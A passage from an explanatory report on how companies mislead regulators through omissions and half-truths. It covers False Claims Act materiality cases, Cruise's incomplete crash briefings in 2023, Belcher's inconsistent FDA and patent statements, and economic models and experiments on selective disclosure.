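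The First Circuit upheld the dismissal of D'Agostino's case. Bexis (2016), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device companies, emphasized the court's remark that the FDA "made none of the payments". D'Agostino could connect the alleged fraud to the money only by arguing that CMS paid because the FDA had approved Onyx, and that the FDA would have refused approval if it had known the truth. But the FDA had not withdrawn its approval in the six years since he made his allegations. In passages quoted in FDA Law Blog's *The Other Shoe Drops on ev3*, the court held that this prevented him from arguing that fraud had produced the approval. It added that CMS's continued payments cast "serious doubt" on materiality. The court feared that allowing the claim would let six jurors in effect take a product off the market when the FDA saw no reason to.

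That fear is reasonable, but the court's test is hard for relators to meet. Refusing to approve a new device is easier than withdrawing one that surgeons have used for years, so an agency might leave in place an approval it would never have granted. FDA Law Blog also reported a later criminal plea concerning ev3, so federal authorities can evidently object to a company's conduct without withdrawing its product.

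The First Circuit's *Nargol v DePuy Orthopaedics Inc* extended *D'Agostino* to a hip implant. Two doctors alleged that the manufacturer had made false statements to get FDA approval, and the court dismissed that part of their complaint. It let them proceed with a separate allegation that the manufacturer had passed off units with hidden defects on doctors who then sought government reimbursement. The distinction makes sense because the FDA's support for a design is not evidence that it would accept a unit that departs from that design.

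In *Campie v. Gilead* (2017), the Ninth Circuit was more willing to hear a case about the FDA. The relators alleged that Gilead had used a key ingredient from a Chinese supplier in its HIV drugs for at least two years before the FDA approved that supplier. Gilead pointed out that the government had kept paying for the drugs after it learned of the alleged violations.

According to Higginbotham, who compared the case with Harman's, the Ninth Circuit gave several reasons for letting it continue. The FDA might have granted its approval because of fraud. It might also have kept the drugs on the market for reasons unrelated to whether the violations mattered. The government's later payments were for drugs that complied with the rules by then, so they were weak evidence of whether it would knowingly have paid for the earlier ones. The two sides also disagreed about what officials had known and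 when.

Both *D'Agostino* and *Campie* reached the appeals courts before any trial, so the stage of the case does not easily explain their different results. The First Circuit treated the FDA's inaction as decisive, while the Ninth Circuit wanted evidence of the reasons for it. The Ninth Circuit's approach follows *Escobar* more closely, because the Supreme Court called payment despite knowledge of a violation "very strong evidence", not a complete defence. It also costs more, since finding those reasons may require questioning agency officials under oath.

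### Why an agency might keep paying

Companies accused of fraud often point out that the government kept paying them. The objection is that an agency may have other reasons to pay. Cutting off a drug may hurt the patients who take it, and dismissing guards may leave a base undefended. The law may give the agency no choice, as in *Bibby*, where the Department of Veterans Affairs had to honour guarantees on loans that other investors by then held. Officials may also wait for the outcome of a lawsuit before they act. Taxpayers Against Fraud, or TAF, argued in a brief to the First Circuit in *Escobar* that payments made while a case is pending do not disprove materiality.

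Ignoring the payments would also create a problem. The Act exists to protect the government from fraud, and the agency is the alleged victim. If it has examined the facts and says that it got what it paid for, a private relator and a jury should need a good reason to overrule it. In *Harman*, the trial judge worried that letting an agency forgive a completed fraud would defeat the purpose of private lawsuits. Higginbotham answered that the FHWA had concluded there was no fraud to forgive.

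Much of this conflict goes away if courts apply *Escobar*'s words strictly. The Supreme Court referred to "actual knowledge that certain requirements were violated", and an official who has read a relator's allegations does not yet know that they are true. In *Escobar*, the parents' complaint covered payments up to July 2011, but the Massachusetts health department did not establish the full extent of the violations until March 2012, so the First Circuit could not infer from those payments what an informed official would have done.

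Some later cases come closer to the standard. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against a relator who said a military contractor had inflated its counts of the soldiers using its recreation facilities. Government auditors had investigated the allegation, disallowed none of the costs and continued to award the contractor a fee for exceptional performance. In *D'Agostino*, by contrast, the First Circuit relied on what the agencies did "in the wake of" the allegations, which is weaker evidence unless the agencies had investigated them.

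A payment is therefore most informative when the official knew the specific fact, had the power to refuse, and could have refused without much harm. The FHWA met the first two conditions, since it had measured and photographed the units Harman brought in and could have revoked its approval. But refusing might have been very expensive. A prospectus for investors in one of Harman's companies estimated that a recall would require replacing about a million units. Higginbotham thought the danger of leaving a deadly device on the roads gave the FHWA an even stronger reason to reject it, and he found no sign that the agency was protecting itself. The clean crash tests after the verdict make his conclusion easier to accept, although he did not base the decision on them.

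### What the company has to know

Even a material half-truth does not create liability without scienter. Under the Act, a company acts knowingly if it knows that its information is false, deliberately avoids finding out, or recklessly disregards whether it is true. *Escobar* added that the company must also know that the requirement it broke is material to the government's decision. The government does not have to state that the requirement is material. In the Court's example, a contractor supplying guns that don't shoot cannot excuse itself by pointing out that the contract didn't require them to work, since any reasonable person would realise that they must.

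Trinity also argued in *Harman* that the FHWA's rules were ambiguous and that it had followed a reasonable reading of them, so it could not have known that it was breaking them. Companies often used this defence, and some offered readings that their lawyers had thought of only after the lawsuit began.

The Supreme Court rejected that version of the defence in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023). Relators alleged that pharmacies had reported inflated figures as their "usual and customary" prices to government health programmes while charging many customers less. The Court held that scienter depends on what the company believed when it submitted its claims. A company that thought its claims were false cannot escape liability by arguing that someone else might have honestly read the rule another way.

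The pharmacies also argued that misreading a legal phrase is not fraud, because it is a mistake about law and not a false statement of fact. Justice Thomas answered that the pharmacies had reported their own "usual and customary" prices, which implied facts about what they charged, and had not offered a definition of the phrase. A court could give the same answer to a company that describes its product as compliant with a safety standard, if the description implies that particular tests took place.

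Under *SuperValu*, a company that understood a rule is in a weaker position than one that honestly misunderstood it, even if the rule was ambiguous. A court considering Trinity's state of mind would therefore look at its emails from 2004 and 2005 and ask whether its staff believed they had to report the narrower channel. An honest mistake about the missing drawing would still be a defence. Triple Canopy would find it harder to claim a misunderstanding if it did forge the scorecards, because people rarely forge evidence of meeting a requirement they think they have met.

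### Only claims for money

All these cases involve someone asking for government funds. The definition of a claim covers requests to the government and to people who spend federal money on its behalf. The Supreme Court applied it broadly in *Wisconsin Bell v. United States ex rel. Heath* (2025), which concerned E-Rate, a programme that subsidises internet and phone services for schools and libraries. Private telecommunications carriers pay into the programme's fund, and Wisconsin Bell argued that requests for reimbursement from it were not claims on government money. According to Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases, the Court held that the Act applied because at least some federal money had passed through the public treasury on its way to the programme.

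But the Act requires a claim for payment. The Supreme Court said in *Escobar* that the Act is not "an all-purpose antifraud statute", and it creates no general duty to tell regulators the truth. A safety submission that is not a request for payment is outside the Act, however misleading it is. Boeing's requests to the AEG to delete MCAS, for example, were not requests for money.

A misleading safety document can still matter under the Act if it later leads to a government payment. A relator might use one against a company that sells the government an aircraft, a medical device or an AI system, but would have to connect the document to the bill and show that the omission was material to paying it. Harman could sue over a crash-test report with a missing drawing only because states had claimed federal money for the guardrails. He would have had no case under the Act if Trinity had sold them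 only to private landowners.

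## What happens when separate agencies are given different accounts?

A company may also have to explain itself to several agencies that do not pay it. On 3 October 2023 the driverless-car company Cruise briefed five groups of officials about a crash in San Francisco the night before. One of its cars had run over a woman, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise did not volunteer to any of the five groups that the car had dragged her, and only some of them found out that day.

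Three of the groups came from regulators with power over Cruise: the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which is the federal road-safety agency; California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars; and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates services that carry passengers. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) noted that the two state agencies have overlapping jurisdiction. The other two groups worked for the city.

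The fullest account comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM), hired to investigate. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the CPUC. The investigators interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents, but did not interview any of the regulators.

### What each body heard

A human driver in a Nissan hit the woman first, threw her into the path of the Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car then hit her, and its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was. Early news stories left out the Nissan and blamed Cruise, and its managers spent much of the night trying to correct them.

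At 3:45 a.m. engineer Matthew Wood told colleagues that the car seemed to have moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees attended a 6 a.m. meeting where this was discussed. By 6:28 a.m. Cruise had a 45-second, nine-camera video that showed the dragging.

The briefings all came later. For most of them, Cruise planned to summarise the crash, have Wood play the full video and wait for questions.

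| Body | What Cruise said about the dragging on 3 October | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's Office | Nothing | Played twice over a poor connection |
| NHTSA | Nothing, in the meeting or in a written report | Cut out before the dragging; Cruise sent a full copy that afternoon |
| California DMV | Nothing explicit | Disputed; Cruise supplied a full copy on 13 October |
| CPUC | Nothing | None that day; Cruise supplied a full copy on 19 October |
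| City transport, police and fire departments | Confirmed it when officials asked | Played in full several times |

Cruise's staff had prepared to discuss the dragging with NHTSA. According to notes from their planning meeting, the deputy general counsel considered the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team drafted an answer in case anyone asked. But the video kept freezing, and Wood paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. A Cruise lawyer who had attended later told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car moved again, and that he expected questions once NHTSA had the complete version.

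Some of those present also recalled Wood saying that the last thing you would want to do is move with a pedestrian underneath. Others thought a NHTSA official had said it first and Wood had agreed. Wood was probably explaining why the car stayed put while firefighters freed the woman. But an official who hadn't seen the end of the video could easily have concluded that the car had never moved with her under it, so if Wood did say it, the remark was a half-truth, whether or not he realized it.

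The two sides still disagree about the DMV meeting. According to the California DMV (2023), the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees who attended said that Wood had played the full version, though one agreed with the DMV, and a forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought he had probably played the full video but that a bad connection may well have hidden the end. Two employees told the investigators they had heard that a colleague at the meeting was relieved the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging, and one of the two remembered the phrase "we dodged a bullet".

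A Cruise employee phoned the CPUC and followed talking points that did not mention the dragging. The CPUC's analyst, Ashlyn Kong, mainly wanted to know whether the car had been carrying a passenger. The employee says he offered to show her the video, but Kong swore in *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause* that he did not. His version has some support, because a Cruise manager wrote on 10 October, before any dispute, that the company had offered to show it.

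### Can a video disclose a fact by itself?

Cruise says it meant to disclose the dragging by showing video of it. The meeting with the city departments supports this, since the plan worked once the video played properly. A fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again. The officials watched the video as many as six times, and when one official asked if the car was moving with the woman underneath, Cruise's staff said yes. Two Cruise employees seeing the video for the first time noticed the second movement immediately.

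Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. The firm found it implausible that Cruise would send the video to NHTSA while trying to hide the same facts from the DMV. The DMV did find out through NHTSA, a DMV spokesperson told CalMatters (2023).

This is decent evidence that Cruise did not plan to keep the dragging secret permanently. The city meeting is weaker evidence than it seems, because the employees who had argued for showing the full video there had not yet watched it and did not know that it showed the dragging.

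Other viewers of the video missed the dragging. The Cruise vice-president who briefed the Mayor's Office said she noticed the car move but not that it dragged the woman. The company's chief legal officer said he left the DMV meeting still unaware of the dragging because he had been watching the officials instead of the screen. Several employees recalled that some DMV staff looked away in shock when the Nissan hit the woman.

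The spoken summary also affected what people looked for. Cruise was anxious to show that the Nissan had caused the crash, so it directed attention to the first few seconds. As Grice's account predicts, an official who hears a company explain a crash will assume that the company would say so if its car had dragged the victim. The summary alone was therefore a half-truth, and it was all the officials had if the video froze. If they saw the video clearly, the two together were arguably a full disclosure, though a poor one.

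The explanation is weakest for what Cruise did after the NHTSA meeting. At least one of its lawyers knew that the video had cut out, and Cruise could have told the officials what they had missed in one sentence. It sent the video to NHTSA that afternoon without doing so, and did not send it to the DMV for another ten days. Leaving officials to discover the fact themselves is hard to defend, because Cruise's own notes called it the biggest issue.

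Cruise treated journalists worse. It told them that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting" the woman, which its press team believed when they drafted the statement. Staff kept giving it out that day after managers knew it was false. The clip Cruise showed reporters stopped before the dragging, so it didn't correct the statement. The head of communications reasoned that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press".

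### The written report and the penalties

About an hour after sending NHTSA the video, Cruise filed the written report that NHTSA requires within a day of such a crash. The form asked for the "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal drafted the report and said he did not know about the dragging. The draft went to two company lawyers who had attended the NHTSA meeting, but nobody discussed adding the dragging. In a second report, on 10 October, Cruise said there were no updates. It finally described the dragging in its third report, on 3 November, after GM pressed it to.

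The DMV had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of how the car had behaved and partly because Cruise had not disclosed the second movement. The DMV said this omission had made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe.

In December the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) ordered Cruise to show why the commission should not punish it for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. In one of those comments, a blog post, Cruise said it had "proactively shared information" with the DMV, the CPUC and NHTSA, including the full video. This was roughly right about NHTSA, but the CPUC had received the video only after formally requesting it. Grouping the agencies together made Cruise look as candid with all three as it had been with NHTSA.

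Cruise first offered $75,000 to settle and later agreed to $112,500. According to Claims Journal (2024), this was the maximum penalty, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld information. The count ended on 19 October, when Cruise sent the commission the video. The written answers sent with it mentioned the car pulling over but still not the dragging. The commission therefore seems to have accepted that a company can disclose a fact by video if the agency has its own copy and can replay it.

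Federal authorities were stricter about the written report. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for not fully reporting the crash, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. In November, prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced a deferred prosecution agreement in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Under the agreement, Cruise admitted the charge, agreed to pay $500,000 and accepted three years of obligations, including a safety compliance programme. NHTSA already had the full video when the report arrived, but the prosecutors did not treat that as making up for the omission.

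Cruise's admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent, but the two may concern different acts. When Cruise published the findings, it said the conclusion covered its oral briefings, whereas the charge concerned the written report. The charge also covers an intention to "influence" an investigation, which may require less than a plan to conceal. As with Boeing's admissions, no trial tested the question.

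### An old range and a critical one

The officials Cruise briefed differed mainly in how much they managed to see. Belcher Pharmaceuticals, by contrast, gave two agencies different descriptions of the same thing, each of which helped the company with the agency that received it.

Belcher applied to the FDA in November 2012 to sell an injectable form of epinephrine (adrenaline), according to Winston & Strawn's *Chief Scientific Officer's Contradictory Statements to the FDA and the Patent Office* (2021). Belcher originally made the drug at a lower, more acidic pH, then switched to a range of 2.8 to 3.3, which it described to the FDA as the "old" range. Merchant & Gould's *Federal Circuit Affirms Belcher's Chief Science Officer Engaged In Inequitable Conduct* (2021) explains that Belcher made the switch to speed up approval. A drug regulator has less to check if a formulation resembles one it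 already knows.

A patent applicant has to show that an invention is new and not obvious. The patent examiner found an earlier document describing epinephrine solutions with a pH of 2.2 to 5.0, a range that includes Belcher's. According to Harness IP, Belcher replied that its narrower range "was unexpectedly found to be critical" for reducing racemization, in which the drug turns into its less active mirror image. The examiner cited this "criticality" as a reason for granting the patent.

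The two descriptions do not strictly contradict each other, because an old range might later turn out to matter a great deal. But "unexpectedly found" implies that Belcher had discovered something, and the examiner did not know how familiar the range was. In *Belcher Pharmaceuticals, LLC v. Hospira, Inc* (2021), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, agreed that Belcher's chief science officer had withheld material information about the pH range and the drug's impurity levels. The supposed improvement was already public, but the examiner had not seen the evidence.

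The same officer had worked on both the drug application and the patent, so Belcher could not blame poor communication between departments. According to Haug Partners' *Belcher Pharmaceuticals' Patent Held Unenforceable by the Federal Circuit*, he tried to excuse the omission by citing his understanding of what the patent claimed. The trial judge rejected this explanation and found that the officer had intended to deceive, and the Federal Circuit affirmed that finding.

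The conflicting accounts came to light because a rival, Hospira, applied to the FDA to sell its own epinephrine product and Belcher sued it for patent infringement. Hospira's defence was inequitable conduct, which makes a patent unenforceable if the applicant deceived the patent office. This is difficult to prove because it requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional deception, according to JD Supra. The National Law Review reports that the courts found that the withheld information was "but-for" material, meaning that the office would not have granted the patent if it had known, and that intent to deceive was the only reasonable inference. The trial judge had also held the patent's claims obvious, so Belcher would have lost even without the deception.

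### The duty of candour

Belcher's officer had to do more than avoid making false statements to the patent office. Everyone substantively involved in a patent application, including the inventors and their lawyers, has a duty of candour and good faith. They must disclose anything they know that would undermine the claim to a patent or is inconsistent with a position they are taking. This rule covers even inconsistencies that would not have changed the examiner's decision, so an applicant can break it without losing the patent in court.

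In 2021 two US senators complained that drug companies were telling the FDA that a product was the same as an existing one and then telling the patent office that it was new. The office responded with the USPTO's *Duties of Disclosure and Reasonable Inquiry During Examination, Reexamination, and Reissue* (2022), a notice published that July. It cites *Belcher* and sets out what the office expects:

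- Applicants should make sure that their statements to the patent office and to other agencies about the invention are consistent.
- A party that discovers an inconsistency must promptly correct the record, even if the mistake was in a submission to another agency.
- A party must make a reasonable inquiry before submitting a document, which may include reviewing what it sent to or received from the FDA.
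- A company should not wall off its patent lawyers from those seeking FDA approval so that the patent lawyers never learn of a material fact.

The notice also says that giving material information to another agency while withholding it from the patent office violates the duty. An examiner who has reason to think FDA submissions would help can demand them.

The patent office said its notice only clarified existing duties. Chun (2022), in *Get Your Story Straight*, thought the notice went "far beyond requiring candor". Katzenellenbogen and Stewart (2022), in *What USPTO's Disclosure Duties Notice Says And Doesn't Say*, expected lawyers to disagree about whether it clarified the law, especially on the duty to investigate. A duty to disclose covers only what a person knows, but a patent lawyer can breach a duty to investigate by never opening the FDA file, which may be enormous for a large drug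 company.

Many apparent contradictions also have an innocent explanation. The FDA may ask whether two drugs work the same way in patients, while a patent may cover a new method of making one of them. A company can truthfully answer "the same" to the first question and "new" to the second. The notice partly allows for this because its call for consistency concerns "the claimed subject matter". The word "same" in an FDA filing should therefore not be enough to condemn a patent. Belcher's case was worse because its statements to the two agencies were about the same pH range.

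### Why separate agencies differ from two offices

Boeing could at least argue that informing one part of the FAA was informing the FAA. This argument is much weaker for separate agencies. NHTSA is a federal agency and the DMV is a California one, and nobody would expect a crash video sent to one to appear in the other's files. The argument is weaker still for drug applications, because companies often make their submissions to the FDA in confidence, according to Mondaq's *The USPTO's Increasing Focus on FDA Submissions and the Duty of Disclosure*. A patent examiner may have no way of seeing them. In some payment cases, courts have used one agency's response to undermine a claim about money another agency paid, but they were asking whether the fact mattered to the government, not assuming that the agencies shared files.

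Each agency also sets its own requirements, so the same omission can break one agency's rules but not another's. NHTSA required a written account of what happened after the crash. The DMV also had a form with a narrative section, but Cruise concluded that the form applied only to cars operating under a testing permit, and this car was operating under a deployment permit. The DMV therefore relied more on the meeting, where the video may have failed.

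When a company is accused of deceiving one agency, its disclosure to another can count for or against it. Quinn Emanuel took Cruise's disclosure to NHTSA as a sign that Cruise had not meant to deceive the DMV. But in *Bruno Independent Living Aids v. Acorn Mobility Services* (2005), which the USPTO notice cites, someone had disclosed an earlier invention to the FDA but not to the patent office, though they had worked on both submissions. The Federal Circuit treated this as evidence of an intent to deceive.

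Disclosure to one agency proves that the company knew the fact, and usually that it understood why the fact mattered. It suggests good faith towards another agency only if the company could expect the fact to reach that agency too. Cruise could expect that because NHTSA and the DMV were looking into the same crash. Belcher had much less reason to expect the patent examiner to see its drug application, and it benefited because he didn't.

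The DMV learned about the dragging within days because officials at two agencies talked. The inconsistency in Belcher's accounts mattered only once Hospira had a commercial reason to attack the patent, and the case did not end until 2021, almost nine years after the drug application. If no rival had wanted to sell the drug, nobody might have compared the two files. The applicant has access to both from the start, which is the best argument for the patent office's demand that applicants compare them, even if the office overstated how much of that demand was already law.

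## Why does a regulator not assume the worst about silence?

The examiner who handled Belcher's patent didn't know what the company had told the FDA. But an official who can't see a company's files can still draw conclusions from what the company leaves out. If a company could easily prove that its product is safe and doesn't, the obvious conclusion is that the evidence is unfavorable. Economists have worked out when this reasoning pushes companies to disclose everything and why it often doesn't.

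### How silence can give a company away

Suppose a regulator rates products for safety from 0 to 1, and every score is equally likely. Each company knows its own score, can prove it, and wants the regulator to think it is as high as possible.

If every company keeps quiet, the regulator can only assume the average, 0.5. A company with a score of 0.8 then gains by proving it, and so does every other company above 0.5. The companies that are still silent all score below 0.5, so the regulator now assumes 0.25 for them. Companies between 0.25 and 0.5 therefore disclose too, which lowers the regulator's estimate again. In the end, only a company with a score of zero has nothing to gain from disclosing.

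Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out this argument in separate papers in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling. The regulator in this argument learns the truth even though it assumes that the company is selfish, whereas Grice's listener fills in what a speaker left out by assuming that he is cooperating.

If unravelling always worked, a pure omission could never deceive a regulator, and the law would only have to deal with false and misleading statements. But it depends on several assumptions:

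- The company has the finding, and the regulator knows that it does.
- The company can prove the finding and cannot fake it.
- Disclosure costs the company nothing. It doesn't give away a trade secret, for example.
- Everyone agrees on which findings are good, and the company always wants to look better.
- The regulator draws the right conclusion from silence and can act on it.

Sellers often stay silent in practice, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) treats why they do so as one of three main theoretical questions about disclosure. In the Boeing case, the first assumption failed because the AEG did not know there was anything new to disclose.

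### When the company may have nothing to report

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change their company's share price if released but not its future earnings. This information isn't a trade secret, so harm to the business doesn't explain their silence. Dye argued that investors can't tell whether a manager has the information, so a silent manager may be hiding bad news or may have nothing to disclose.

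The same doubt can apply to the safety scores. Suppose each company learns its score with probability p, whatever that score is, and a company that hasn't learned its score can't prove this. An informed company will disclose its score if it is higher than t, the score the regulator assumes for silent companies.

The silent companies are then a mixture. A share 1 − p of all companies know nothing, and their products average 0.5. A share pt know that they score below t, and their products average t/2. The regulator's estimate must equal the average for the whole mixture:

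t = [(1 − p) × 0.5 + pt × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + pt]

This rearranges to pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0. The solution is t = s/(1 + s), where s is the square root of 1 − p.

If p is 0.75, then s is 0.5 and t is one third. In a group of 100 companies, 25 don't know their products' scores, and those products average 0.5. Of the 75 that do know, 25 have products that score below one third, with an average of one sixth. The products of these 50 silent companies average one third, as the regulator assumed. The regulator treats a product that scores 0.1 as if it scored one third, because it can't distinguish that product's maker from a company that never ran a test.

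The regulator knows that half of the silent companies are hiding something, and its estimate is right on average. But it can't tell which companies those are, so it overrates the product that scores 0.1 and underrates the typical untested product.

Assuming the worst would correct the first of these errors but make the second one larger. If the regulator treated every silent company as a zero, the informed companies would disclose, but the regulator would treat the 25 uninformed companies as if they made the most dangerous products possible. This might be acceptable if the test is quick and cheap, since those companies could run it, but it is much harder to justify if the test takes years.

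The table shows what happens as the regulator becomes surer that companies know their scores.

| Chance that a company knows its score | Informed companies stay silent below | Share of silent companies that are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% |
| 96% | 0.17 | 80% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |
| 100% | 0 | Unravelling is complete |

Even a 1% doubt lets the makers of the worst products hide by staying silent. The regulator's estimate for silent companies is low in that case, but it is still above 0.01, so a product that scores 0.01 seems better than it is.

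### Why it pays to look uninformed

When p is 0.75, the regulator rates a tested product at 0.56 on average and an untested one at 0.33, because a company that has tested its product can show a good score and hide a bad one. This advantage depends on keeping the test secret. If the regulator knew about the test, it would take the company's silence as a sign of a bad score.

*Evidence and skepticism* (2025) proves a more general version of this. In the equilibrium that is best for the recipient, a sender always gets a worse response if the recipient believes the sender has more evidence, whatever evidence the sender actually has. A company that wants to withhold a finding therefore has a reason to play down how much it has tested, as well as what the tests found.

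Witnesses create the same problem as sellers. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* notes that a listener may be unsure both of the facts and of how much the speaker knows about them. Its example is Alberto Gonzales, a former US Attorney General, whose motives it describes as still unclear some ten years later.

A regulator can reduce its doubt about a company's silence by asking whether the company tested its product before asking for the result. A company that did run the test would have to lie to deny it, which is riskier than keeping quiet. If it admits the test but won't give the result, the regulator has good reason to assume the worst.

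Bringing in an independent certifier doesn't necessarily help. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, model a profit-maximising certifier. The certifier chooses a scheme in which only some sellers learn their quality, which recreates the situation Dye described, so the market gets only partial disclosure. A regulator that wanted as much transparency as possible would choose a less precise test, because more sellers would get certified and unravelling would then reveal more information than a precise test that fewer sellers took.

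### Reporting the best of five results

A company can also mislead a regulator by reporting only its best result. Suppose it runs five independent tests, each equally likely to give any score from 0 to 1. The average score is 0.5, but the highest of the five averages five sixths, or about 0.83, because five random scores divide the range into six gaps of equal average length. The chance of at least one score above 0.9 is about 41%, compared with 10% for a single test.

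The company can then truthfully report that its product scored 0.83 in testing. This is a half-truth if the regulator will naturally assume this is the only result or a typical one. It may work better than silence, because a regulator that has received a good score has less reason to wonder what is missing.

A regulator that knows there were five tests can correct for the selection. If the best score was 0.83, the other four can be anywhere between 0 and 0.83, so they average about 0.42, and all five together average 0.5. The regulator can't do this calculation without knowing the number of tests, so that number can be as important as the score, whether the company makes aircraft, drugs or AI systems.

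*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost, including fuel. Even if the chart is accurate, a sensible customer would wonder why the salesman chose it and whether another comparison would have favoured a different furnace.

In *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019) study firms and political campaigns that use personal data to decide what to tell each consumer or voter. They find that selective disclosure can benefit both sides, depending partly on how much competition there is and whether the recipients are wary. A shopper, for example, may be glad to hear only about the features he cares about. A safety regulator has less to gain from selective disclosure, because the facts it most needs are often the ones that would hurt the company's application.

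### Two agencies in the same room

A company that deals with two agencies can speak to each privately or make one statement to both. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons modelled this choice in 1989 for "cheap talk", meaning statements that a speaker can make without expense or penalty and that nobody can check.

They found that a speaker whom neither audience could believe in private may be believable in public, an effect they called mutual discipline. The following example, with invented numbers, is based on Belcher's dealings with the FDA and the patent office. Suppose a drug company wants the patent office to think its formula is new and the FDA to think it is old. Convincing the patent office that the formula is new gets the company a patent worth $5 million if the formula really is new, but only $1 million if it is old, because a rival might get the patent overturned. If the FDA believes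 the formula is new, the delay costs the company $3 million either way.

If the company could speak to each agency privately, it would always tell the patent office "new" and the FDA "old", so neither agency would learn anything. If it has to make one public statement instead, a company with a new formula gains $2 million by saying "new" and a company with an old one loses $2 million by saying it, so both tell the truth.

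A second audience can also make things worse, because a speaker who would be credible with one audience in private may not be credible when the other is listening.

Mutual discipline would not have helped much with the 737 MAX, because it works only when a company wants different things from its two audiences, and Boeing had reason to want both FAA groups to see MCAS as a minor change. A single statement to both groups would still have been useful, because someone on the airworthiness side might have known it was out of date and objected.

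Farrell and Gibbons's results also apply only to claims that nobody can check, whereas a regulator can often ask for test data or a video. *Lobbying with two audiences* examines statements that the speaker can prove, and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Mutual discipline disappears, and in some cases the speaker reveals everything to each audience in private but not when both are present, probably because proof that helps with one can hurt with the other. Joint meetings could therefore reduce what a company volunteers. This matters less where disclosure is compulsory, as under the patent office's duty of candour.

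### Are people suspicious enough?

All these models assume that recipients reason well about silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this assumption in a simple game. One player had private information and decided whether to give it to another player, who then had to act. The theory predicts that the first player will disclose because silence would count against them.

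The senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. On average, the senders accurately predicted what receivers would do, and how much they withheld was closely related to those predictions.

This is a worse failure than the one Dye described. The investors in his model overrate some silent companies and underrate others, but they are right on average. Overly trusting receivers overrate silent senders as a group, so a sender gains by withholding bad news even when everyone knows it has the information.

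### How well half-truths work

In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) studied what happens when a person says something true in order to mislead. They call this paltering, and it is close to deliberately telling a half-truth.

In one experiment, 80 students each tried to sell a piece of land to a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth far more for commercial use than for housing. The sellers knew that the buyer's company built homes, and they had instructions to ask whether it planned commercial development, which it did. Some buyers admitted this, some lied, and the rest gave true but misleading answers, such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

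| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price sellers would accept | Buyer's honesty, rated by sellers once they knew the truth (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Half-truth | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The half-truth misled sellers almost as well as the lie did. It also damaged the buyer's reputation about as badly. None of the differences between the two was statistically significant, but with only 80 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate one.

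People who tell half-truths judge them more kindly. In an online experiment, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Half the participants could tell the truth or lie, and 55% of them lied. The others could tell the truth or reply that the car drove smoothly and had recently started in freezing weather. Of these, 71% chose the half-truth, although it gave them a 60% chance of a $1 bonus, compared with 80% for the lie in the other group. They also rated it much more ethical than the other group rated the lie.

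In another experiment, pairs of people negotiated over land by online chat. Buyers told to mislead with true statements rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7. Once the sellers learned the truth, they rated the same buyers at 2.8. Of the buyers told to answer honestly, 20% gave a misleading true answer anyway.

Misleading the seller wasn't clearly profitable in that experiment. Among pairs that reached a deal, buyers told to mislead made about $1.6 million more than those told to be honest. But 15% of negotiations failed in the group told to mislead, compared with 2% in the honest group, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers included the failed negotiations.

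The researchers also compared half-truths that answered a direct question with ones that the speaker volunteered. In this experiment, 255 participants played the seller and rated their own honesty. They gave themselves 2.7 out of 7 for misleading a buyer who had asked and 3.4 for misleading one who hadn't. According to the paper's abstract, targets judged the answers to questions more harshly, but these ratings came from the sellers. Sellers also felt more obliged to disclose when the buyer had asked, which is another reason for a regulator to ask direct questions even if it suspects nothing.

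In a survey of 184 executives on a negotiation course, 52% said they misled people with true statements in some or most of their negotiations, while 21% said the same of outright lies. The survey needs some caution because other researchers have accused one of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, of fabricating data in different studies, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page recording where the paper's data came from, three of her four co-authors said she had helped to collect data for the executive survey but for none of the other studies. The fourth said he didn't know. If the three are right, the paper's experiments on students and online participants don't depend on data she collected. One of the co-authors, Todd Rogers, has posted the survey data online.

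### Would expert regulators do better?

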